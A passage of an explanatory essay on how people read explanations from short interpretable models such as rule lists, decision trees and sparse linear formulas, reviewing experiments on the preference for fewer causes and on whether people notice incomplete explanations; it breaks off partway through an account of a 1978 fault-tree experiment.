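# How people use explanations from simple interpretable models, and the risk of overgeneralisation

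## Short models, short explanations and the claim about them

A predictive model takes facts about a case, such as a defendant's age and criminal record, and returns a prediction, such as whether the police will arrest that person again within two years. The model is interpretable if a person can read all of its workings. An interpretable model has a handful of conditions or terms, whereas many models that computers fit to past data contain millions of internal values that combine in ways nobody can follow. People built interpretable models by hand long before computers fitted them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) traces point-scoring systems back to a 1928 formula for predicting parole violations.

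The argument for short models is that a reader can see why they made a particular prediction. However, people may accept one or two reasons as the whole explanation and then apply them to cases where they do not hold. If so, the shortness that makes a model readable would also make it easy to misuse, and readers might understand a problem better if each part of it were explained separately. Testing this requires measuring what people like in an explanation separately from what they can correctly infer from it.

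### Three short models

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a reader goes through from the top. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give one that their algorithm found in data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
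- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The first condition that fits a person determines the prediction, and the reader takes that condition as the reason. For a 40-year-old woman with five prior offences, the reason is that she has more than three. A 19-year-old man with five prior offences also has more than three, but that condition comes after an "otherwise" and he already fits the first line, so the reader takes his age and sex as the reason.

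A decision tree is a branching series of questions. Each endpoint, or leaf, stands for all the conditions on the path to it, joined by "and". In *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Hu, Rudin and Seltzer, 2019), a leaf predicts the majority outcome among the past cases that ended up there. Any rule list can be written as a tree. One tree for the Florida data starts with the question of whether the person has more than three prior offences. If so, the tree predicts arrest. If not, the next question is about age. For people aged 18 to 20, the tree then branches on sex and predicts arrest for men. For people aged 21 to 23, it branches on prior offences again and predicts arrest for those with two or three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

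This tree and the list above give the same prediction for every possible person. But the tree reaches its prediction for the 19-year-old man with five prior offences from his record, without using his age or sex. Two models can therefore match in every output and still provide different explanations. Trees that are not equivalent can also perform about equally well on the same data. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) shows sets of near-optimal trees that differ in their rules and size.

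A sparse linear formula multiplies a few facts by fixed weights and adds up the results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) uses one to price flats on the Upper West Side of New York: $350,000 per bathroom, plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. The formula prices a flat with one bathroom and 750 square feet at $840,000 (it sold for $849,000). The reader can explain that figure by comparing the contributions, and here most of the price comes from floor space. Scoring systems work the same way with small whole numbers. Rudin's example has five terms, each worth one point up or down, and totals from −1 to 4 correspond to risks of re-arrest from 11.9% to 95.3%.

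The shortness is usually deliberate. Rudin writes the aim as finding the model *f* that minimises

(share of past cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × (size of *f*),

where size counts rules, leaves or terms. With λ set at 0.01, an extra rule earns its place only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. A condition that matters a great deal to a very small group of people may therefore drop out.

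### Models that decide and models that imitate

A short model may make the decision itself, as it would if a court ran through the four lines above and acted on the result. It may instead be a surrogate, fitted to imitate a larger, unreadable model that makes the decision. These two kinds of short model are easy to confuse because they can look identical on the page.

A short model that makes decisions differs from a surrogate, which explains a larger model, in fidelity, or how closely an explanation's output matches that of the model it explains. A surrogate that agrees with the larger model in 90 cases out of 100 has a fidelity of 90%, so one in ten of its explanations is wrong, and the reader does not know which. A short model that makes the decisions has perfect fidelity because it is its own explanation. Rudin argues that a surrogate cannot have perfect fidelity, since it would then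 make the original model unnecessary.

A surrogate can closely match a model's predictions without using the same features. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record, and both correlate with race in the data. A surrogate with a rule about race could reproduce the predictions fairly well, though the original never used race. Rudin thinks this may be the main flaw in ProPublica's well-known analysis of COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool used in American courts. Its journalists fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

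Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, defend surrogates because models simple enough to read may be too simple to be accurate. They prefer to keep the accurate model and accept some unfaithfulness in the explanation, and their interface shows the surrogate's estimate next to the model's prediction so that users can see the gap. Rudin argues that for tabular data with meaningful features, interpretable models are often not significantly less accurate.

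When a simple model makes the decisions itself, a reader can follow its steps correctly and still be wrong about the model's scope or about the world. A mistake about scope would be to read "more than three prior offences" as the only condition that leads the model to predict arrest, and so conclude that it will predict no arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record. A mistake about the world would be to trust the New York formula's price of $1,190,000 for a flat with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, which sold for $649,000. A reader who calculated the formula's price correctly would have understood the model, but the formula has no term for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

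*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a more dangerous case, in which a model assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. These patients did die less often, but because they received more aggressive treatment. A doctor who inferred that they needed less care would have understood the model's prediction but misjudged the danger of asthma. Readers of a surrogate can make all these mistakes, and can also think the larger model relied on factors it didn't use.

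An explanation read from a simple model can also include unnecessary conditions. In the tree above, a man of 22 with two prior offences passes three tests: no more than three offences, aged 21 to 23, and two or three offences. The third test makes the first unnecessary. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) cites evidence that explanations taken from "interpretable" models can be arbitrarily redundant, and concludes that these models need explaining too.

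### How far an explanation reaches

A global explanation is meant to account for all of a model's predictions, as the whole Florida list does. A local explanation, such as "she has more than three prior offences", accounts for a single prediction or for cases close to it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* that an interpretable model provides both, since a reader can take in the whole model or follow one case through it. A short local explanation can come from a long model. Rudin describes a loan model that could run to several pages of alternative grounds for refusal, where a rejected applicant needs to see only the one that applied to her.

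Local surrogates come in two main forms, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) identifies as a local linear model and a local rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, compare them on a complex model's prediction that a certain person earns no more than $50,000. The linear version lists weights for that person's characteristics and leaves open which other people the weights would fit. The rule version reads: if a person has no education beyond high school, the model will almost always predict the lower salary. For a rule *A* that fits the case *x*, the requirement on the model *f* is

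P( *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) | *x′* satisfies *A* ) ≥ 1 − δ.

When δ is 0.05, at least 95% of the cases that satisfy the rule get the same prediction as the original case. That percentage is the rule's precision, and *MAnchors* (2025) pairs it with coverage, the share of cases to which the rule applies. If 300 out of 1,000 people have no education beyond high school, a rule that applies to exactly those people covers 30%. In a rule list, coverage also depends on position, because a later rule applies only to people not covered by an earlier one.

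The scope of an explanation is the set of questions and cases for which it supports a conclusion, whereas coverage counts only cases. The New York formula supports an answer to "how much more would the model predict with a second bathroom?" but not to "how much would building a second bathroom add to the sale price?" Xuan and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change that would have produced a better outcome. It names the features to change but doesn't show how important they are to the model, though a reader may easily assume that it does.

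Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare simplified models to Newtonian physics, which is accurate enough for much everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. They argue that to trust such a model, people must know where it is accurate, where it fails and where its behaviour is uncertain. They also describe a three-way trade-off between a model's simplicity, its accuracy and the size of the domain it describes. If simplicity is fixed, greater accuracy requires a smaller domain, which gives a reason to divide a problem into parts.

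Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output for a new case. Lipton's strict version requires that a person be able to step through every calculation in reasonable time, which rules out deep trees and unwieldy rule lists. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses this criterion and limits the depth of its decision trees to meet it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measure simulatability by the difference between the model's prediction and a person's guess at that prediction. If the model predicts $840,000 for the flat and a person guesses $800,000, the simulation error is $40,000.

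*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) distinguishes comprehensibility, the ability to apply a model correctly, from plausibility, the willingness to accept it as an explanation. For example, a model that predicts the temperature will rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones is trivial to apply, but nobody would accept it.

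### The argument in five premises

With these terms the worry about short models becomes an argument that experiments can test:

1. People favour explanations that cite few causes.
2. They take those few causes as the complete account.
3. They then apply them to cases and questions where they do not hold.
4. Short models invite this.
5. Explaining the parts of a problem separately corrects it.

Researchers have already made parts of this argument. Bo and colleagues warn that short explanations can be too simplified to be faithful and so mislead users. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) recommends several simple statements, each about a few aspects of the evidence, while also recommending that designers leave out less relevant facts. But any one of the argument's premises could be false while the others hold, and each needs different evidence.

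The simplicity preference is the tendency to favour an explanation that cites fewer causes. An experimenter can test for it by offering two explanations of the same facts, one with a single cause and one with two, and controlling how probable each is. This control is needed because one cause is often likelier than two together, and choosing the likelier explanation is just good reasoning. If people still prefer the single cause when the odds favour two, that would support the premise. Evidence against it would be a preference that vanishes once people know the odds, or a liking for longer explanations, which Fürnkranz and colleagues consider a real possibility. Ratings are adequate evidence for the premise because it is about what people like, but they are poor evidence for the rest of the argument, because *Explaining Explanations* (2018) relays a warning that human evaluations of interpretability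 are biased towards simpler descriptions.

People can like a short explanation without thinking it complete. A driver who accepts "the road was icy" as the reason for a skid may know that speed also played a part. Psychologists have studied at length why people select some causes over others. The relevant measure here is perceived completeness, a person's judgement that an explanation leaves out nothing that matters. An experimenter can test it by removing a relevant cause and seeing whether people notice. The premise that people see short explanations as complete gains support if they rate the shortened version as highly as the full one, and loses some if they ask what else was involved.

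Overgeneralisation means applying a reason or pattern to cases or questions where it does not hold. Detecting it requires questions with known answers, some within the explanation's scope and some beyond it, and participants must be able to reply that the explanation does not settle the matter. Overgeneralisation would be supported if, on questions beyond the scope, people who saw the explanation made more errors in the direction its reason suggests than people who saw no explanation. Without that comparison group, ordinary guessing would be mistaken for overgeneralisation. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, see promise in combining prediction tasks with interviews afterwards, which might help to distinguish a person who applied a rule too widely from one who misread it.

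Showing that short models in particular cause overgeneralisation requires comparing models of different lengths while holding everything else constant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used such a design, showing some participants a formula with two features and others one with eight, for the same flats and with the same predictions on nearly all of them. More overgeneralisation from the shorter formula would support the claim, while equal amounts from both would undermine it, even if people found the shorter one easier to simulate. Rudin's loan applicant complicates this because an effect of short explanations does not establish an effect of short models.

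The proposed remedy is a partitioned explanation, a set of simple explanations that each cover one region or subproblem. A region is a part of the range of possible cases, defined by a condition such as "living area of 2,500 square feet or more". In Bo and colleagues' illustration, a bathroom adds $17,000 to the price of a smaller house and $68,000 to that of a larger one. An experimenter can test the remedy by randomly assigning people to either a single global explanation or a partitioned explanation of the same model, then asking them about cases on each side of the boundary. Better answers from the second group would support the premise. People might instead forget which figure belongs to which region, or apply a figure outside its region.

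A partition into *k* regions with *n* terms each also gives the reader up to *kn* weights, while a global explanation with *n* terms gives only *n*. If the partition outperforms the shorter global explanation, the added detail alone could be the reason, so a comparison with a global explanation of the same length would be more informative.

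## When people prefer fewer causes

Early evidence that people prefer simpler explanations was hard to interpret. In 1993, the psychologists Read and Marcus-Newhall asked people to explain why a woman called Cheryl felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. People rated pregnancy well above a combination of three causes: she had glandular fever, had stopped exercising and had a virus. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, objected that participants may just have picked the more likely explanation. The participants themselves estimated that pregnancy was more likely than the three causes together.

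### One disease or two

Lombrozo used invented diseases to separate the number of causes from their probability. Participants played a doctor on a planet of 750 aliens. One patient, Treda, has sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels but never spots, and a Humel infection always causes spots but never sore minttels. Nothing else causes either symptom. Participants chose the most satisfying of six explanations, which were each disease alone and each pair of diseases.

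When Lombrozo gave participants no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone. Asked why, 39% said that one disease was more likely than two, another 39% said that one was enough to explain both symptoms, and 17% cited simplicity itself.

The people who appealed to probability may have been right. Bayes' rule compares two explanations of the same symptoms as follows:

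P(one disease | symptoms) / P(two diseases | symptoms) = [P(symptoms | one) / P(symptoms | two)] × [P(one) / P(two)]

The first ratio on the right compares how well each explanation predicts the symptoms. It equals 1 here because the diseases always produce their symptoms. The comparison between the explanations therefore depends only on the second ratio, their relative probability before anyone examines the patient.

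Suppose that each disease affects 50 of the 750 aliens, and that having one makes an alien no more or less likely to have another. The chance of having Tritchet's syndrome is then 1 in 15, and the chance of having both other diseases is 1/15 × 1/15, or 1 in 225. Only about three aliens would have both, compared with 50 who have Tritchet's, so people reason well when they prefer the single disease, which is 15 times as likely.

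The odds shift towards the two-disease explanation if the other two diseases are common. If Tritchet's still affects 50 aliens but the others affect 250 and 220, then about 73 aliens (250 × 220 / 750) have both, and the odds are roughly 3 to 2 in favour of the two-disease explanation. If the others affect 610 and 620, about 504 aliens have both, and the odds are 10 to 1.

In Lombrozo's second experiment, each of 144 students saw one of eight sets of disease frequencies. When the single disease was 15 times as likely as the two-disease explanation, 94% chose the single disease. When the two-disease explanation was twice as likely, 67% still chose the single disease, and when it was ten times as likely, 39% did. In a 2016 review, *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, Lombrozo notes that a majority chose two diseases only in the ten-to-one condition. The next most extreme condition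 was three to one, so the ratio at which the majority switched lies between the two. Lombrozo's statistical model puts it at about four to one, with a range of 2.3 to 6. As a group, the students behaved as if they initially thought one disease was four times as likely as two, then adjusted for the frequencies about as much as they should.

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this. On the next page 69% of the students solved a problem that required the same kind of multiplication, and those who solved it were barely more likely to choose the two diseases. Students did choose differently when they saw the result of the calculation. In the fourth experiment Lombrozo used the three-to-two frequencies and told one group how many aliens had each pair of diseases, including the 73 with the relevant pair. Only 17% of that group chose the single disease, compared with 61% of students who saw the frequencies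 without the totals. A second group didn't get the totals but was asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one. In that group 46% chose the single disease, which was not reliably different from 61%.

The preference for a single cause is therefore strongest when people have to work out the odds for themselves. It can also disappear in adults when the task is clearer. Lombrozo's review describes an experiment with plainer numbers and mechanisms in which children aged four to six favoured a single cause much as the students had, but adults did not.

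Choosing the single disease also affected how common people later thought it was. In the third experiment, 108 participants had to learn how common each disease was by watching a series of aliens being tested. When the two-disease explanation was twice as likely, participants who still chose the single disease, Tritchet's, later estimated that 19% of aliens had it. Those who chose the two diseases estimated 8%, and the true figure was about 7%.

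### Which causes people count

Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, distinguish two ways of measuring an explanation's simplicity. Node simplicity is based on the number of causes in the explanation, and root simplicity on the number of causes it leaves unexplained. Suppose a man is tired and losing weight because he has insomnia and a poor appetite, which arose separately. That explanation has two causes, both unexplained. If depression brought on both the insomnia and the poor appetite, the explanation has three causes, but only the depression is unexplained. The first explanation is simpler by the node count and the second by the root count. Treda's case can't show which count people use, because the single-disease explanation is simpler by both.

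Pacer and Lombrozo therefore built two new alien cases. In one, Tritchet's and Morad's diseases together cause the symptoms, and a third disease, Hummel's, can cause both of them. Participants could say that Treda had all three diseases, or that Treda had developed Tritchet's and Morad's independently. Of those who saw this case, 83% chose the explanation with three causes. In the other case, Hummel's can cause Tritchet's, which causes the symptoms by itself. Both explanations then leave one cause unexplained, and participants divided about evenly, with 44% including Hummel's. If people preferred the explanation with the fewest causes in total, they would have left Hummel's out in both cases.

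Only 36 participants remained in that experiment after about half had failed checks on whether they had read the instructions carefully. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, where 291 participants first saw how often the diseases occurred together. When both explanations had one unexplained cause, people's choices followed the frequencies. In the other case, people chose the three-cause explanation more often than its frequency warranted, but only when the frequencies didn't already favour it.

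People's choices follow root simplicity, but when they talk about simplicity they seem to mean the total number of causes. In the second experiment, 25 participants gave simplicity as their reason, and 22 of them had chosen the explanation with fewer causes in total. A designer who asks people which explanation looks simpler could easily get a different answer from one who watches which explanation they choose.

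Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that remembering root causes is useful because it helps people predict and change their effects. Consistent with this, the preference grew when Hummel's disease produced the other two more reliably, even though the overall odds stayed at two to one against the explanation that included it. They also showed that explaining contributes to the memory errors. When the evidence did not favour the three-cause explanation, people who chose it before estimating the frequencies exaggerated the support for it more than people who estimated first.

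For short models, length is a poor guide to which explanation people will find simple. If simplicity is measured by the number of root causes, a rule that cites three unconnected conditions is less simple than a longer account that traces all three to one source.

### Causes left out of the calculation

An explanation that names one cause can be ambiguous about others. "Treda has Tritchet's syndrome" could mean that Treda may have other diseases too, or that Treda has no other disease. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo call the first reading agnostic and the second atheist. They propose one account of the preference for fewer causes, in which people reason as if every explanation were agnostic, even when its wording rules out other causes.

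The main example is a museum's collection of old clocks. Misplaced spring-plugs make a clock run slow and skip hours. Worn gears only make it run slow, and a winding malfunction only makes it skip hours. The table gives the probability of each explanation when all three faults are rare and when all three are common.

| How common each fault is | Reading | Spring-plugs | Gears and winding | Odds, one fault to two |
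|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of clocks | Other faults ignored | 20% | 4% | 5 to 1 |
| 20% of clocks | Other faults absent | 12.8% | 3.2% | 4 to 1 |
| 80% of clocks | Other faults ignored | 80% | 64% | 5 to 4 |
| 80% of clocks | Other faults absent | 3.2% | 12.8% | 1 to 4 |

The two readings agree when faults are rare. When faults are common, it is unusual for a fault to be absent. If each fault has an 80% chance of occurring, "spring-plugs only" has a probability of 3.2% (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2) because it requires two faults to be absent, while "gears and winding only" requires one absence and has a probability of 12.8% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2).

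Vrantsidis and Lombrozo gave 291 people cases like this one and stated the absences in each explanation, so only the atheist reading was correct. Some participants rated which explanation was likelier, given the clock's problems, on a scale that ran five points in each direction. On average they leaned towards the single fault by 1.84 points when faults were rare and by 1.13 points when faults were common, even though two faults were then four times as likely. Of the 96 participants whose answers could show which reading they used, 43% favoured one fault throughout and only 14% switched to two faults when two were likelier. In a follow-up that listed all eight combinations of present and absent faults, people still leaned towards the single fault.

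These participants were judging likelihood, so the result is about what people infer as well as what they like. It also makes the choices in Lombrozo's ten-to-one condition look worse. Lombrozo counted every alien with Tritchet's, including those that also had other diseases. If the answer "Tritchet's" is taken to mean "only Tritchet's", it would fit fewer than two of the 750 aliens, while about 470 would have only the other two diseases. Anyone who chose Tritchet's in that sense chose an explanation almost 300 times less likely than the alternative.

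If people ignore absent causes, drawing attention to those causes should reduce the error, and it did. In one experiment, participants had to work out which machines workers had refilled with oil in a factory. The correct switch from one cause to two appeared in 16% of participants when an extra machine would have made no difference to the evidence, and in 34% when it would have changed the amount of oil used.

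A third experiment tested whether preferences change when the absence of a cause has effects of its own. Some participants read about machines that were either on or not on. They preferred the explanation with one machine by 2.52 points when machines were rarely on, but preferred the one with two by only 0.90 points when machines were usually on. Other participants read about machines that were always running, in either a high-power or a low-power mode. Their preferences reversed almost symmetrically, from 2.19 points in one direction to 1.89 in the other. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo allow that other factors may contribute to the preference for fewer causes, such as one cause being easier to think about. This ease would not have favoured either explanation in the high-power and low-power version, because both had to mention all three machines.

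### Doing more with less

Sehl, Friedman and Denison instead propose that people like simple explanations because they like efficiency in general. Their paper, whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, reports seven experiments with 2,820 participants. The researchers preregistered all seven, committing to their plans before collecting data. Participants learned of a simple and a complex way to produce an outcome, then judged which was more appealing, either as an explanation of the outcome or as a method for producing it.

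People judged explanations and methods in much the same way. Without statistics on how common or reliable the causes were, they preferred the simple option for both. With those statistics, the preference often shrank or reversed for both. The researchers, quoted in Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, reason that the goal of an explanation is to describe what caused an outcome, and that citing fewer causes achieves this more efficiently. The news summary's statement that participants "consistently favored" simpler options is true only of the tasks without statistics.

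The similarity between the judgements is good evidence that the preference isn't peculiar to explanations, but weaker evidence that efficiency is the reason for it. A two-step method has more that can go wrong than a one-step method, so people who knew nothing about reliability might have preferred one step because they expected it to work more often. *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* reports two studies with 766 participants on whether simplicity makes judging explanations more accurate or more efficient, and its title suggests the answer is accuracy. That question is narrower than whether people generally like to get things done with less.

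Both accounts can be true. Neglect of absent causes explains how people misjudge the odds when they are given the numbers. A preference for efficiency could explain why a single cause appeals to them when they have none.

### When people prefer more causes

However, a 2017 study by Zemla and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to everyday explanations with more causal mechanisms. The study used real explanations from sources such as Wikipedia and Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for accessible answers. *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Zemla's team drew a causal model of each explanation and counted its mechanisms. Longer explanations also received higher ratings. One proposed reason for the preference for more mechanisms is that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable.

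Real explanations differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to attribute higher ratings to the number of causes alone. A writer who knows the subject will probably mention more causes and also write a better answer, and raters did give higher marks to explainers who seemed expert. Still, Blom and colleagues review other findings that also suggest people prefer fuller explanations. Lim and Oppenheimer found that satisfaction rose with the complexity of an explanation, and rose faster when the event was complex. Bechlivanidis and colleagues found that people liked added detail even when they considered it causally irrelevant.

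These results conflict with the alien experiments less than they seem to. In Treda's case, the single disease and the pair of diseases are competing explanations, so a participant who accepts one doesn't need the other. In everyday explanations, a further cause usually adds to the others instead of replacing them. The Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* gives the example of behaviour that depends on both genes and environment, where an account that mentioned only one would be inaccurate. Someone can therefore prefer one disease to two and still want an explanation of behaviour to include both genes and environment.

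*Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) argues that preferences for simple and complex explanations come from two opposing rules of thumb. People take few causes as a sign that an explanation was likely before considering the evidence, and many causes as a sign that it fits the evidence. Both rules have some basis in Bayes' rule. Suppose a plane crashes, and either its landing system failed, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or its wings and engine both failed, with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000. If either would certainly cause a crash, the landing-system failure is 1,000 times as likely. Now suppose that black smoke came from the engine before the crash. If a landing-system failure would produce both smoke and a crash only once in 10,000 times, while the double failure always would, the odds become 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 to 10, making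 the double failure ten times as likely.

To test for the two rules, Johnson and colleagues told people about elves with invented diseases that "can" cause certain symptoms, and gave no numbers. One group judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have one disease or a particular pair, and favoured the single disease by 2.19 points on a scale running five points in each direction. Another group judged whether an elf with the single disease or an elf with the pair was more likely to develop both symptoms, and favoured the elf with the pair by 1.41 points.

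The second rule should matter more when causes are unreliable, because then it is uncertain how well each explanation fits. Johnson and colleagues returned to Treda and varied how often the diseases produced their symptoms, while keeping the two explanations equally good at predicting those symptoms. People favoured the single disease by 3.81 points when diseases always produced their symptoms, by 3.00 when each disease in the pair did so 90% of the time, and by about 2.5 at 80% and 70%. In an experiment with 390 people, the preference for one cause was strongest for physical systems, such as ultraviolet waves, and weakest for social ones, such as the teamwork of a volleyball team. Even for social systems with unreliable causes, people favoured one cause by 1.22 points. Two opposed rules can explain why the preference weakens, but in these experiments the second never outweighed the first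 when people had to choose an explanation.

The preference for fewer causes can reverse, depending on how the causes are arranged. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports that 544 adults strongly preferred one cause to two when two separate effects needed explaining, as in Treda's case. The preference was modest when the two causes jointly produced a single effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement. Learning how causes produce their effects can also weaken the preference. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo describe the results of a 2023 paper by Zemla and colleagues as variable, with people less drawn to one cause, or more drawn to several, when they had this information. This may help explain the ratings of everyday explanations, which often describe how something works as well as naming its causes.

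Blom and colleagues studied the same question using explanations from a machine called Consensus. This system applies formal logic to vessel movements and written reports to infer, for example, that a boat is fishing illegally. Its full chain of reasoning is too complicated for most users, so the researchers wrote three rules that each remove one type of information, and applied them in turn to produce progressively shorter explanations. They showed explanations about maritime patrol and weather prediction to 123 members of the public and five industry experts.

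Participants generally preferred the more complex explanations but wanted the low-level logical steps removed. They gave lower ratings to complex explanations with unnecessary common sense or background knowledge, and the experts did not find the background knowledge useful. Satisfaction depended on how well the causes fit together. Blom and colleagues conclude that the type of information matters more than whether an explanation is simple or complex. Five experts are too few to show what experts in general want, and satisfaction ratings do not measure whether anyone understood the system better.

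Of these experiments, this one is the most like reading an interpretable model. Its participants saw shorter and longer versions of the same chain of reasoning, much as a reader might see a rule list with four lines or eight. Lombrozo's participants instead had to decide which of two rival explanations was true. Their preference for one disease is good evidence that people favour fewer causes when causes compete and the odds are hard to work out, but it gives little reason to expect them to prefer four lines to eight. The ratings of everyday and machine explanations suggest that many people would choose the longer version if the extra lines contained something they wanted to know.

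## When people treat a partial explanation as complete

The second premise of the argument about short models is that people treat the few causes they are shown as a complete explanation. The preference for fewer causes isn't evidence for this, since people can like a short explanation and still know it leaves things out.

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications and wrote that people are good at choosing one or two causes, out of a sometimes infinite number, to be the explanation. Miller also wrote that people rarely if ever expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. If that is right, it counts against the idea that people treat a partial explanation as complete.

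### What speakers leave out

Most of the research behind Miller's claim is about people giving explanations. In one example, a story by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, a Mr Jones dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. The story is a few paragraphs long, but the psychologist Denis Hilton's diagram of it contains more than 20 events and 30 causes. People who explain the crash mention only a few of them, usually the unusual ones. Kahneman and Tversky asked readers to complete a sentence beginning "if only". Readers were more likely to change Mr Jones's route if he had taken an unusual one, and his departure time if he had left early. Similarly, people explain the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger by its faulty seals and not by the oxygen in the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both.

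Speakers also leave out what they think the listener already knows. Slugoski and colleagues gave people a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. Participants then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. They mentioned causes they thought the other person didn't know about. A participant who mentioned only the circumstances might still have believed that George's character mattered as much.

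Whether listeners mistake a partial explanation for a complete one depends on what they infer from its omissions. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in a conversation expect each other to say as much as the situation requires and no more. So a listener can reasonably assume that a missing cause was either obvious or unimportant to the question. This assumption is riskier with a short model. A rule list may omit a condition simply because it affected few past cases, and the algorithm that fitted the list did not account for what its readers know.

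People do seem to make this kind of assumption. Tetlock and Boettger asked participants to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied for either 3 or 31 hours a week. Participants made less extreme predictions when they also read irrelevant facts about him, apparently because they assumed the facts mattered. In a later experiment, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the experimenters had picked the facts at random. This shows that people expect what they read to be relevant. It doesn't show that they expect whatever they don't read to be irrelevant, which the premise requires.

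Miller also describes listeners who want more than one cause. When Leddo and colleagues asked why Fred went to a restaurant, people rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as more likely than "Fred was hungry". This is a mistake about probability, since two facts can't be more likely together than either is alone, but people satisfied with a single cause would not make it. When McClure and Hilton asked for the best explanation of an ordinary action, however, people did choose the goal alone. Kulesza and colleagues varied the explanations that a music service gave for its song recommendations. Users liked the accurate but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification when given them, as people would if they had noticed that something was missing.

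### Asking people how complete an explanation is

No causal explanation is literally complete. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) uses the philosopher J. L. Mackie's definition of a cause as an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Challenger's faulty seals fit this definition. They could not have destroyed the shuttle without oxygen, but they were enough in combination with oxygen and other conditions. A shuttle can also explode in other ways. A full explanation would have to list all the other conditions, so it is more useful to ask how complete an explanation seems to people.

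Korman and Khemlani tested this in *How people detect incomplete explanations*. In their first experiment, 51 participants imagined they were teachers marking students' explanations of an unfamiliar event, such as why a factory device called a Zindo narrows an aperture. They rated each explanation from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). A second experiment, with 50 new participants, left out the explanations with only one statement. The table shows the average ratings, where C is the event to explain.

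| Type of explanation | Content | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single link | A causes C | 2.71 | – |
| Causal chain | A causes B, and B causes C | 3.56 | 3.26 |
| Common cause | A causes B, and A causes C | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| Common effect | A causes C, and B causes C | 3.02 | 2.83 |

Korman and Khemlani explain the ratings by the number of possibilities a person has to imagine. Suppose someone on a walk starts to sneeze. "Being outside made her breathe in pollen, and the pollen made her sneeze" describes a single sequence of events, which fits into one mental model. "Being outside caused sneezing, and having a cold caused sneezing" requires two models, because either cause could have produced the sneezing on its own. On this account, people judge an explanation complete if it fits into one model and incomplete if it needs more.

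Single links, such as "A causes C", don't fit this account. They need only one model, so on this account people should find them complete, but people gave them the lowest ratings. When Korman and Khemlani included the single links, the explanations that needed one model scored 3.13 on average and the others 2.93, which was not a reliable difference. The researchers treat the single link as an exception to their theory.

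A simpler interpretation is that people want to know how a cause produces its effect. Only the chain contains an intermediate step. The common-cause explanation has two statements, but the first does not explain why C happened, so together they explain C no better than a single link does. The ratings for single links did not differ reliably from those for common causes and common effects.

These ratings count against the second premise. Each line of a rule list is a single link ("more than three prior offences, so predict arrest"), and people rated the completeness of single links below 3, the middle of the scale. A linear formula is more like a common effect, because several features contribute to one price, and people didn't find that form very complete either. However, these participants were looking for gaps because they were marking students' work for completeness, and someone who reads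 a rule list to find out about a prediction may not look for any.

The ratings also suggest that people judge completeness by how well the parts of an explanation connect, which has little to do with how many causes are missing. If pollen and the cold both contributed to the sneezing, the story about pollen leaves out the cold, which the lower-rated explanation includes.

### Removing causes to see whether people notice

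In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein removed causes from a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full tree had six branches for specific reasons a car might fail to start, such as a weak battery or a fault in the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many out of 100 failures belonged to each branch.

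People who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". They assigned 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition system and 5.1% to mischief or vandalism. Another group saw a tree without those three branches. The missing causes had not become any rarer, so this group should have counted them under "all other problems":

7.8% + 19.5% + 14.4% + 5.1% = 46.8%

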